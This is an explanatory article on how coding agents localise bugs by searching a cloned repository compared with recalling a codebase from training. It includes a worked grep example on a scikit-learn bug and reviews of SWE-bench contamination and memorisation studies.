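# Coding agents that search a codebase to diagnose bugs, compared with relying on memorised knowledge

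## What are the two ways a coding agent can know about a codebase?

A coding agent is a program that runs a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text and code, and carries out the commands the model writes. Developers use coding agents to write software, answer questions about it and find out why it is broken. When a developer reports a bug, the agent can draw on what the model learned in training and, if it has a copy of the source code to search, on what it finds there. Researchers have tried to measure how much each contributes, but this is difficult because a correct answer looks the same whichever one it came from.

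### One bug, handled twice

Django is a popular Python framework for building websites. Augustin reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that Django's login code did unnecessary work. The method in that title takes a username and a password and looks the user up in the database. On a site with several ways of logging in, the method may receive neither, because the visitor's credentials belong to a different login system. It still queried the database for a user with no name, then ran the password hasher, which takes a lot of computation. Augustin suggested a two-line check that makes the method stop early. The report gives the names of the class and the method, but not the file that contains them.

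A model can name the file from memory. In a transcript in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 received only an identifier for this bug and part of its description, with no code. It answered with the right path, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, the right method and the two lines of the fix.

GPT-5.2 put the check in the wrong place, at the top of the method, though OpenAI describes the recalled code as the exact patch. In Django's published source, the check comes after two lines that look for the username under another name. A site that identifies people by email address, for example, may pass the address under that name. The username is then empty until those lines run, so a check at the top would reject a valid user. The recalled code also fetches the site's user model inside the method, as an older version of Django did, but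 that line had moved elsewhere by the time of Augustin's report. GPT-5.2 did label its answer approximate, which was fair because it had blended code from different versions.

An agent with a copy of Django's source could go about it differently. It would run grep, a command that prints every line in a set of files that matches a text pattern, and search for `class ModelBackend`. One of the matching lines is in `backends.py`. The agent would open that file, read the method, see the username lookup and put the check below it. None of this requires having seen Django before. (Augustin had also pasted the method into the report, with a comment at the right spot, so an agent with the full text would have had more help than GPT-5.2 got from its fragment.)

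### The parts of the process

A repository consists of a project's source files and the recorded history of changes to them. A clone is a full local copy of a repository. An issue is a written bug report or request filed with the project; Django's developers call issues "tickets". A patch is a change to the code, written as lines to remove and lines to add. Developers usually propose a patch as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. The log of Augustin's Django ticket records each step, from the ticket to pull request 11451 to the change that closed it. The patch that a project's developers used to fix an issue is called the reference patch, or gold patch.

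The first step in fixing a bug is localisation, which means finding the files, functions or lines that cause the bug or must change to fix it. The second is repair, which means writing a change that works. GPT-5.2 localised Augustin's bug perfectly but got the repair slightly wrong. Answering questions about code involves similar steps. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) separate locating the relevant code from understanding it and combining the pieces into an answer. They observe that much of an agent's effort goes into locating the code.

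A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "run this grep command". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. In agentic search, the model chooses each new query based on the results so far.

An agent has to choose what to read, partly because everything the model reads this way must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and current models from Anthropic take a million. Context windows have grown a great deal, but large projects are still bigger. The codebases in the benchmark SWE-bench, described below, average 438,000 lines without their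 tests, which is over four million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. A model's accuracy also tends to fall as irrelevant material builds up in its window, an effect that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues discuss as "context rot".

### What memory and a clone can each offer

Memorised knowledge is what a model can state from training alone. It is available immediately and needs no tools. It is also very broad, because a model may have seen thousands of projects, along with documentation, release notes and old arguments between developers that may not appear in the code.

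A major weakness of memorised knowledge is that it comes without a date or source. A model's training data includes nothing published after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2023 for the much older Claude Opus 3. Newer models have later published cutoffs, such as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. But knowing the cutoff isn't enough to tell which version of a file a model knows best, since a project such as Django has had many public versions.

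*Dated Data* (2024) showed that a model's effective cutoff for a particular resource can be far from the reported one, partly because web crawls contain old copies of pages and model developers fail to remove all the near-duplicates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoff dates that developers publish with the dates that models give when asked and with test results. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's date was January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024, while the tests pointed to boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. Asking a model is therefore not a reliable way for a programmer to find out whether it has seen last spring's release of a library.

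Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues give two more reasons to distrust a model's memory of a particular repository. Models recall specific facts from training less reliably than they read them from the context window, and are more likely to make things up when they rely on recall. Developers also can't retrain a model after every change, so its knowledge of an active project starts to go out of date with the first change after training.

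A clone, by contrast, contains the exact code for the version at hand, including changes made this morning and code that was never public. An agent that has read it can point to a file and line for the developer to check. But the agent has to find the right passage and read the code piece by piece. A search for the wrong word finds nothing useful, and a search for a common word can return pages of raw text that take up room in the context window.

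A clone includes the project's history, so a clone made today also contains the fixes for old bugs. An agent being tested on one of those bugs could find the human solution with an ordinary search and copy it. To prevent this in its own tests, the research group Epoch AI deletes all history later than the original issue and cuts off network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### General knowledge and recall of a particular project

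Every search depends on things the model learned in training, so memory and search are not always alternatives. Another Django bug illustrates this. Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django's pattern for valid usernames ended in `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break.

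Knowing how `$` behaves is general programming knowledge, and an agent without it could read the right line in the right file and see nothing wrong. Knowing that Django keeps this pattern in its `contrib.auth.validators` module is knowledge of one project, which an agent can get from a clone of the repository instead of from memory. A model may also remember the bug itself. Grosse proposed new symbols for both the start and the end of the pattern, but a reviewer found that changing the start made no difference, and Django's source today has only the change to the end. A model that produces this final version after seeing only the bug's identifier, as Gemini 3 Flash did when OpenAI tested it, is recalling the fix rather than diagnosing the bug.

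It is hard to tell from a model's answer which of these kinds of knowledge it used. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gives a model a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code, and asks which file needs to change. The model could answer correctly because it remembers that bug, knows roughly how the project is laid out, guesses well at how programmers name files, or finds the path in the issue text. To rule out the last explanation, the paper also scores the issues that contain no paths. To separate the others, it compares results on different sets of issues. General skill should carry over to similar issues in other well-known projects, so a model that does well only on the benchmark's projects is relying on familiarity with them. A model that does well on the benchmark's old issues but badly on recent ones from the same projects has probably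 memorised individual issues.

A model's recall can also be more or less detailed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, grade it by whether the model can name the affected file or symbol, explain the logic of the repair, or reproduce the patch or its tests.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Most experiments on this subject use the bugs collected in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

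In each task the model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. It does not see the tests that will judge it. The evaluators apply the patch and run two groups of tests:

- tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, which check that the bug is gone;
- tests that passed both before and after, which check that the patch has not broken something else.

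A task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. The resolve rate, also called Pass@1, is the share of issues an agent resolves in a single run.

In the first results, the best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. It could not search the codebase, so a keyword-matching program chose files for it in advance. At one typical setting, that program missed every file in the reference patch in almost half of the tasks. Even when given the correct files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%, so finding the right files was far from its only problem.

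Some of the tasks were also unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. Three people labelled each task separately, and OpenAI removed any task if even one of them found a serious problem with the issue's wording or its tests, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, and it soon became the standard test for coding agents.

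*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from Django and over 80% come from just five projects. About 87% are bug fixes, and about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Small, old bugs in some of the world's most widely copied Python code are about the best case for memory, which makes the benchmark awkward for comparing searching with remembering.

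SWE-bench scoring accepts some bad patches and rejects some good ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that one in five "solved" patches is semantically wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed and would not have merged many of them. Correct patches can also fail. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent could read the whole repository, fix the bug properly and still fail, while a model that remembered the original fix would know the name. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, citing both the faulty tests and signs that models had seen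 the tasks in training.

A resolve rate measures how often an agent's patches pass the tests, but not whether the agent found the faulty code by searching or already knew where it was. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to withhold the code, disguise it, or use bugs that the model cannot have seen.

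## How does an agent search a cloned repository to diagnose a bug?

An agent's search starts from the text of the issue, which the harness gives to the model along with instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then issues commands and receives their results until it signals that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost.

*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes an agent that runs this cycle with a core loop of just 100 lines of code. The loop contains no knowledge of debugging, so the model decides what to search for, which lines to read and when to stop searching.

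### A worked example from scikit-learn

scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning. Its class `RidgeClassifierCV` learns to sort data into categories. It tries several values of a setting called alpha, measures the errors that each value produces on data held back from training, and keeps the best one. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV*, the documentation page for version 0.19, the class could also save all of these errors if the user set `store_cv_values=True`. In fact, the class rejected that argument. scikit-learn's *Release History* lists the bug among those fixed, with the number 10297, and credits the fix to Mabel Villalba-Jiménez.

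The trajectory below (the record of an agent's actions and observations) is an illustration, not a real run. The code comes from a version of scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model.ridge* before the fix. The line numbers are approximate, and the outputs are what the code should produce.

Suppose a user reports that the class doesn't accept `store_cv_values`. The agent might start by reproducing the problem:

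```
$ python -c "from sklearn.linear_model import RidgeClassifierCV; RidgeClassifierCV(store_cv_values=True)"
TypeError: __init__() got an unexpected keyword argument 'store_cv_values'
```

Next, the agent picks out strings that are likely to appear in the source code, such as the names of classes, functions, arguments and files, which programmers have to spell the same way everywhere. Here it can search for `RidgeClassifierCV` and `store_cv_values`. The rest of the error message isn't useful to search for, because the words "got an unexpected keyword argument" come from Python, not scikit-learn.

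Error messages written by a project's own developers are usually better clues, because searching for one can lead straight to the line that produces it. But grep searches one line at a time, and programmers often split long messages over two lines. In the same scikit-learn file, an error message saying that `cv!=None and store_cv_values=True` are incompatible is split just before "are incompatible", so grep would miss the full message but find the first half.

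If the issue had contained no useful names, the agent could have listed the project's files and used the folder names to guess where to look. In this case it can go directly to the class:

```
$ grep -rn "class RidgeClassifierCV" sklearn/
sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py:1161:class RidgeClassifierCV(LinearClassifierMixin, _BaseRidgeCV):
```

The output gives the file, the line and the two parent classes from which `RidgeClassifierCV` inherits code. The agent then searches that file for the argument:

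```
$ grep -n "store_cv_values" sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py
818:                 copy_X=True, gcv_mode=None, store_cv_values=False):
825:        self.store_cv_values = store_cv_values
992:        if self.store_cv_values:
1006:                 store_cv_values=False):
1013:        self.store_cv_values = store_cv_values
1040:                                  store_cv_values=self.store_cv_values)
1043:            if self.store_cv_values:
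1046:            if self.store_cv_values:
1047:                raise ValueError("cv!=None and store_cv_values=True "
1128:    store_cv_values : boolean, default=False
1138:        Cross-validation values for each alpha (if `store_cv_values=True` and \
1225:        Cross-validation values for each alpha (if `store_cv_values=True` and
```

`RidgeClassifierCV` starts at line 1161, so only the last match belongs to it, and that line is documentation. The agent can now suspect that the developers described the option but never added it. To check, it opens the constructor, the method that runs when a user creates an object of the class. The command `sed` can print a range of lines:

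```
$ sed -n '1254,1259p' sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py
```

The six printed lines show a constructor with six arguments, from `alphas` to `class_weight`. `store_cv_values` is not one of them, which explains the error. The constructor stores `class_weight` and passes the other five arguments to the constructor of its parent class, `_BaseRidgeCV`. The parent accepts `store_cv_values` at line 1006 and turns it off by default. If the agent reads on to line 1044, it will see that the parent passes the setting to a helper class that calculates the cross-validation errors, then saves those errors if the setting is on. `RidgeCV`, another class in the file, adds only documentation to the parent, so it also accepts the argument.

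There are still two possible explanations. The developers may have forgotten the argument, or they may have left it out deliberately because saving the errors doesn't work for classifiers. In the second case, the mistake would be in the documentation. The agent could read more code to find out, but it is quicker to run some. Python lets a program change an object's settings after creating it, so the agent can turn the option on by hand without editing scikit-learn:

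```
$ python - <<'EOF'
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import RidgeClassifierCV
X = np.array([[0.], [1.], [2.], [3.], [4.], [5.]])
y = np.array([0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1])
clf = RidgeClassifierCV()
clf.store_cv_values = True
print(clf.fit(X, y).cv_values_.shape)
EOF
(6, 1, 3)
```

The class has saved an error for each of six data points and three values of alpha. The option therefore works, and all the user lacks is a way to turn it on. (The middle number counts the columns of labels. The old documentation also allowed for a result with only two dimensions, but this class always converts its labels into a table first, so there are always three.)

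Before editing the constructor, the agent could search for `RidgeClassifierCV(` to find the code that calls it. Existing calls will keep working if the new argument comes last and is off by default. The agent would then make the change, rerun the command that failed, run the module's existing tests and stop. The developers made the same repair. Debian's *File: ridge.py* is a later copy of the module, in which the constructor takes `store_cv_values=False` as its last argument and passes it to the parent class. Its documentation lists only the three-dimensional result.

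A model that has memorised scikit-learn well could skip some of these steps and open the right file immediately, but it could also have memorised the wrong version. Current releases call the file `_ridge.py` and the argument `store_cv_results`, and searching this older clone for either name would find nothing.

### Search tools and limits on their output

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first agents to work on SWE-bench in this way. The agent's successful runs resembled the example above. With GPT-4 Turbo, it resolved 286 tasks in the full benchmark, and all of those runs began either by creating a file, typically to reproduce the bug, or by searching for a file name or a string. The agent usually searched a whole directory for names from the issue before narrowing the search to specific files and lines. From the fifth turn on, it mostly edited and ran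 code, and it went back to searching when the output gave it new information. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones took 21 on average.

SWE-agent has three special search commands. `find_file` finds files by name, `search_file` looks for text in one file, and `search_dir` looks for text in all files in a directory. The `open` command displays up to 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The agent can then scroll or jump to a given line. It can also use ordinary shell commands.

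The harness limits how much text reaches the model. If a search has more than 50 results, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests a more specific query. A search for `alpha` in scikit-learn would exceed this limit, but a search for `store_cv_values` in `ridge.py` would not. SWE-agent also keeps only the last five outputs in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line. This leaves room for more steps and removes views of files that the agent may have edited since, but an agent that needs code from ten steps ago has to open it again.

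Yang and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time. They used GPT-4 Turbo and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks.

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% |

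The worst result came from a search tool modelled on those in code editors, which shows one match at a time with a "next" button. The agent tended to go through every match, sometimes until it had used up its budget or its context window, whereas a person would look at a few and try a better search term.

The special search commands helped only slightly. The standard version resolved 54 tasks, and the version without them resolved 47. This comparison doesn't measure the value of searching itself, because the agent could still run grep and find in the shell. A version that showed matches one at a time did worse still, resolving 18 fewer tasks than the standard one. These results come from a single model with a 128,000-token context window, about an eighth of what current models have, so the best limits today may well be looser.

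### Agents that use only a shell

The SWE-agent team later removed most of these tools. Its newer agent, mini-SWE-agent, has only bash, the standard Linux command line. Gulati notes that the model doesn't need to produce tool calls in a special format, because the harness finds the command in the model's ordinary text and runs it. In the package description for mini-swe-agent 2.3.0, the team writes that it emphasised tools and special interfaces heavily in 2024, and reports that the new agent scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

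The 74% score shows that a capable model can search well enough with standard commands to resolve most of these issues. The rise from 18% can't be credited to the simpler design, because the two scores come from different sets of tasks and, more importantly, from models of different generations. SWE-bench also runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard, on which every model uses the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, so differences between the models' scores can't come from better search tools.

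With only a shell, the model itself has to limit how much its commands print. It can use grep to list the names of matching files instead of the matching lines, restrict a search to one folder, or print only the first 50 results. In the scikit-learn example, the agent printed six lines of the constructor instead of the whole file, which has well over a thousand lines. Without these limits, a single command can fill a large part of the model's context window, unless the harness cuts the output short.

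Commercial agents combine the two approaches to different degrees. Anthropic's Claude Code has separate tools for reading files, matching file names and searching file contents, as well as a shell. OpenAI's Codex does most of its searching through the shell, and OpenAI tells the model to prefer ripgrep, a faster version of grep, in the instructions published with Codex's source code.

In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) train small models only to find the files relevant to an issue, leaving the repair to a larger model. Their harness gives the model a list of the repository's top-level files and folders, and a read-only terminal. The model has ten turns, with up to five tool calls in each. When the turns are about to run out, the harness reminds the model to submit an answer. If it still submits nothing, the harness uses the files it has opened as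 its answer. The agent also has an embedding index, a database it can search by describing what the code does, whereas grep requires it to guess the words the programmers used.

### Fixed pipelines

An agent that chooses its own steps can follow a false lead for twenty turns or stop too soon. Some researchers therefore fix the steps in advance and ask the model to fill in the result of each one.

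The best-known system of this kind is *Agentless* (2024), which works in three phases:

1. **Localisation.** The program makes an outline of the repository that leaves out the detailed code, and the model picks suspicious files from it. An embedding index adds files with code similar to the issue text. The model then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit.
2. **Repair.** The model sees the code at those places, together with the issue, and writes several possible patches.
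3. **Patch validation.** The model writes tests that try to reproduce the bug, and the program picks the best of them by running them on the original code. It then ranks the patches using that test and the project's existing tests, and submits the top one.

Agentless would probably handle the scikit-learn bug well, since `RidgeClassifierCV` and its parent are in the same file. It would have more trouble if the parent were in another file that the localisation phase had missed. An agent could see the parent's name in the class definition and search for it, but Agentless can't go back to fetch more code. It runs code only after writing the patches, so it can use the results to choose a patch but not to revise where it located the bug.

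The first step of Agentless also lets the model rely heavily on memory, because the model chooses files from an outline before it has read the code inside them. A model that remembers the project, or even the particular bug, has a clear advantage. The task is similar to the one that Liang and colleagues set, in which the model sees no code. Agents in a free loop can also use their memory to choose where to look, but they normally open a file before they edit it and can then choose a different one.

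Fixed pipelines have advantages, especially for models that aren't good at planning or using tools. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified form of Agentless that locates only the relevant files, not the classes, functions or lines within them. The model can then spend more of its reasoning on the repair, and the researchers can train it on the single task of writing a patch.

Public leaderboards can't show which approach is better, because the systems on them use different models and their makers don't have to disclose how they work. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reviewed 80 systems submitted to the Lite and Verified leaderboards. The systems ranged from single models with no agent loop to teams of several agents, and no one design consistently scored best. Most of the top entries used proprietary models, notably Claude 4 Sonnet.

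### How much of an agent's work is search?

Entire, a company that records the work of coding agents, analysed 1,983 recorded sessions, which it calls checkpoints, in *How We Improved Agentic Search*. The sessions came from the development of its own command-line program. The agents made 202,142 tool calls, or about 100 per checkpoint, and Entire classed 98,555 of them (48.8%) as search-related.

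| Type of search-related call | Number | Share of search-related calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 48,322 | 49.0% |
| Searching with shell commands | 23,180 | 23.5% |
| Searching with a dedicated tool such as grep | 23,136 | 23.5% |

(These types add up to 94,638 calls. Entire doesn't explain the remaining 4%.)

The agents used the shell and the dedicated search tools almost equally often, even though those tools exist so that agents don't need the shell to search. However, Entire's shell category also includes listing files and checking whether a file exists.

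The 48.8% figure counts every file read as a search, but agents also read files for other reasons, such as to check the exact text of a line before changing it. Without the reads, the two kinds of searching make up about 23% of all tool calls. The data comes from one company's work on one project and covers new features as well as bug fixes. An agent that only diagnoses a bug writes little code, so searching and reading probably make up a larger share of its work.

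## What do models remember about well-known codebases?

The simplest way to find out what a model remembers about a codebase is to ask it about a bug without showing it the code. If the model can still name the faulty file, it must have learned something in training that would save an agent some searching. It is harder to tell whether the model remembered the bug or guessed well.

### Naming the faulty file

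Liang and colleagues set this task to ten models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2024 and May 2025, asking for one file path per issue. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file that the reference patch changes:

accuracy = (issues with a correct path ÷ all issues) × 100

On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy at picking the correct file ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for OpenAI's o3. The repositories contain 764 Python files on average, so random guesses would almost always be wrong.

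The paper's example of a correct answer is `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, the same file as in the `RidgeClassifierCV` example above. The scoring is strict, so a model that gave the file's current name, `_ridge.py`, would get no credit.

In 135 of the 500 Verified tasks, the issue text reveals the path of a file that needs to change. When Liang and colleagues left out issues that mention file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50%. But this filter leaves some clues, such as the class name in the title of Augustin's Django report.

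For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on other sets of issues:

- 200 tasks from the full SWE-bench that are not in Verified;
- 344 issues from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn that are newer than SWE-bench;
- about 155 early issues from pandas and PyTorch, which are very popular but not part of SWE-bench;
- tasks from 11 projects written mainly in C#.

The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models in the first version of the paper, from June 2025.

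| Set of issues | All issues | Issues with no path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 49% |
| pandas and PyTorch | 46% | 38% |
| C# projects | 25% | 12% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the drop on newer issues to models having memorised individual issues ("instance-specific memorization"). They attribute the drop on pandas and PyTorch to models being more familiar with the projects in SWE-bench ("repository-bias memorization").

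The evidence for repository-bias memorization is weaker than it looks, because the results changed. The paper's abstract says accuracy on outside projects is at most 53%. That was true in June, when Claude 4 Opus scored highest at 53%, but in the December 2025 version's figure, Claude 4 Opus reaches 56% and o3 reaches 55%. The text also still gives 50–68% for newer issues, while the figure now shows 43–59%. The researchers seem to have updated the figure but not all of the text.

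With about 155 issues, a score could easily be off by eight points in either direction, so a three-point difference hardly matters, and the averages are more informative. In June, the models averaged 13 points higher on newer issues from SWE-bench's projects than on issues from pandas and PyTorch. In December, they averaged 50% on both sets. If the models knew Django and SymPy unusually well, they should have done better on new issues from those projects than on issues from pandas, and in the newer data they didn't. They still scored 17 points higher on Verified than on either of the other sets, which fits memory of individual issues better than knowledge of the projects.

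### How far can good guessing go?

A programmer who had never heard of a bug could often guess which file contains it. In Python, a class's import path usually mirrors the folders and file where the class is defined. Users import `RidgeClassifierCV` from `sklearn.linear_model`, which gives the folder, and `ridge.py` is a natural name for a file about ridge models. Django's default settings refer to its login class as `django.contrib.auth.backends.ModelBackend`, which is the file's path with dots instead of slashes, followed by the class name. GPT-5.2 could have named `backends.py` just from knowing how to configure a Django site.

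Conventions like these make the C# comparison hard to interpret. C# doesn't require folders to match the names in the code, so an exact path is harder to guess even for a model that understands the project well. Most of the correct C# answers also seem to have come from the few issues that mention a path. The drop of up to 47 points that the paper highlights is therefore weak evidence about memory.

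A second experiment helps separate guessing from remembering. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet either the issue text alone or the issue text with a list of every file path in the repository. The models never saw any code. The researchers compared Verified with 500 issues from five other Python projects, including Ansible and Langchain, in the bug collection BeetleBox. They also used issues from January and September 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks.

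The table shows how often the answer included at least one correct file. The first number in each cell is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Set of issues | Issue text only | With list of file paths |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% / 71% | 84% / 82% |
| BeetleBox | 43% / 45% | 69% / 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 35% / 39% | 87% / 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% / 30% | 74% / 70% |

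The models found a correct file for roughly a third of the issues from 2025, which they can't have seen in training, going by the training cutoff that Prathifkumar and colleagues give. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the task "should be logically impossible to solve" with so little information. The models must have used clues in the text, naming conventions and general knowledge of the projects. Such guessing is useful, but the same models scored much higher on Verified, at 71–73%.

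The second column matters more for deciding whether an agent needs a clone. Given a list of paths, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on Verified. Much of the models' difficulty with unfamiliar issues therefore came from not knowing the file names. An agent with a clone can get the same list with a single command.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, that the models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified than on BeetleBox. This comes from a stricter measure, under which the answer must include every file in the developers' fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this for 65% of Verified tasks and 12% of BeetleBox issues. But it is much harder to list every file in a five-file fix than in a one-file fix, and the researchers don't adjust for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was 8 points lower on Verified under the stricter measure and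 31 points lower on BeetleBox, as one would expect if BeetleBox's fixes involve more files. The looser measure is safer here because it gives an advantage to sets with many files per fix, and the models still score much higher on Verified.

Clearer issue descriptions in Verified probably explain little of the gap. OpenAI's reviewers removed tasks with vague descriptions from Verified, but the models did almost as well on Liang and colleagues' 200 other SWE-bench tasks, which didn't go through that selection. Prathifkumar and colleagues also removed vague issues from their BeetleBox sample by hand.

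The models did well even without file paths in the issue text, so they weren't only copying paths from it. They did much worse on newer issues and on other well-known Python projects, so they weren't only guessing file names either. These comparisons can't show whether a model remembers a specific fix or has a good memory of the project as it was when someone reported the bug. SWE-bench's issues are old, so their code has had more time to spread across the web. Some of Liang and colleagues' "newer" issues also predate the training cutoffs of the newest models they tested, so those models may have seen them too.

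### Reproducing the code itself

File names are easy to guess partly because they are short. A whole function is much harder to guess because programmers can write the same logic in many ways, so later versions of Liang and colleagues' paper add two tests in which the model has to produce code.

In the first, the researchers remove functions from a file. The model gets the issue text, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and has to write them as they should look after the fix. The researchers then compare its version with the developers' version, using sequences of five consecutive tokens:

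overlap = (five-token sequences that match ÷ five-token sequences compared) × 100

This measure is sensitive to small changes. The condition in Augustin's fix is `if username is None or password is None`. If each word is one token, the line has eight tokens and four five-token sequences, all of which contain `or`. A model that wrote `and` instead would score zero on this line, even though the other seven words would be right.

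The models reproduced the wording of SWE-bench's code much more closely than that of similar code from newer issues. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench's tasks and 18.2% on the newer issues, a difference that naming conventions can't easily explain.

But a model can score well here by remembering the project's code without remembering the bug. The buggy and fixed versions of a function usually share most of their lines, and both have been public for years. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. On Verified, the code from Claude 4 Opus overlapped with the fixed version 6.2 percentage points more than with the buggy one, the largest difference in the experiment. This suggests some memory of the fixed version, though a model that worked out the fix itself would also produce code closer to that version.

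The other test gives the model the beginning of a piece of code and asks it to continue. The score is the share of tasks in which the continuation matches the original word for word:

verbatim rate = (tasks with an exact match ÷ all tasks) × 100

The rate of exact matches on Verified was between 11.7% and 31.6%, depending on the model. That is high for exact matches, but Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified. Without results for code that the models hadn't seen, we can't tell how many of the matches were just the most obvious way to continue.

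Older research shows why such a baseline is necessary. Before SWE-bench, researchers often tested bug-fixing programs on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs first released in 2014. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave models the start of a file from this and other collections and checked whether the models predicted the next five tokens exactly. The small open model codegen-multi, trained on data up to 2022, was right 82% of the time on Defects4J. In one case it reproduced the rest of an excerpt, including the programmers' comments.

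Ramos and colleagues also tested code from repositories that were new in 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. On average, the models predicted 47% of the five-token sequences in Java and 48% in Python. Much of any program is routine, and a good model can predict those parts without having read them. Exact matches over longer stretches should be rarer, so predictability doesn't fully account for the results of the prefix test, but it probably accounts for some of the matches.

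They add that a model may not memorise everything in its training data. At least 83% of the projects in SWE-bench Lite appear in The Stack, a large public collection of code that many developers use to train models. Yet Llama 3.1 70B predicted SWE-bench Lite's code only slightly better than new Python code, at 46% against 44%. Ramos and colleagues concluded that newer models with more training data were less prone to memorising these benchmarks. Just over a year later, OpenAI found that three commercial models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified.

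### OpenAI's audit

In the tests so far, every model was asked the same question in the same way. OpenAI tested models more aggressively in its February 2026 audit, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified.

GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the reference patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorised about the task. It could change the instructions and the question, write the first words of the other model's reply, and adjust its approach in response to the replies. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 had the answers, it could have leaked them in its questions, so a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for such leaks. OpenAI's staff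 also read the examples they published.

The published examples show three different kinds of memory:

| Model | What GPT-5 provided | What the model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task identifier and part of the issue's title | File, method and the two lines of the fix, in the wrong place |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task identifier and a short description of the change | File, method, a two-line comment and four lines of code |
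| Gemini 3 Flash | Task identifier only | File, new pattern and line numbers of the change |

The Gemini example is the hardest to explain as a guess, because the prompt contained no hints about usernames, patterns or line breaks. Gemini did get the issue text slightly wrong by crediting Grosse with suggesting the pattern that Django eventually adopted.

OpenAI's description of the Claude example is misleading. OpenAI says the model recalled the exact change that developers made to the table-handling code in Astropy, an astronomy library. But the developers' patch *deletes* the comment and the four lines that Claude quoted. Those lines had been in Astropy's published code, so anyone who knew that file could have recited them. GPT-5's question had already revealed that the patch was meant to stop an automatic conversion. The example is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 remembered Astropy's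 source code in detail, but not that it remembered the fix.

The audit proves that these models had seen at least some of the tasks, or web pages that discuss them. It doesn't show how common this is, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks received a "strong" rating. Chen and colleagues, who revealed each issue bit by bit, found that every model they tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. Fifteen turns of determined questioning can also bring out knowledge that a model wouldn't use when simply asked to fix a bug.

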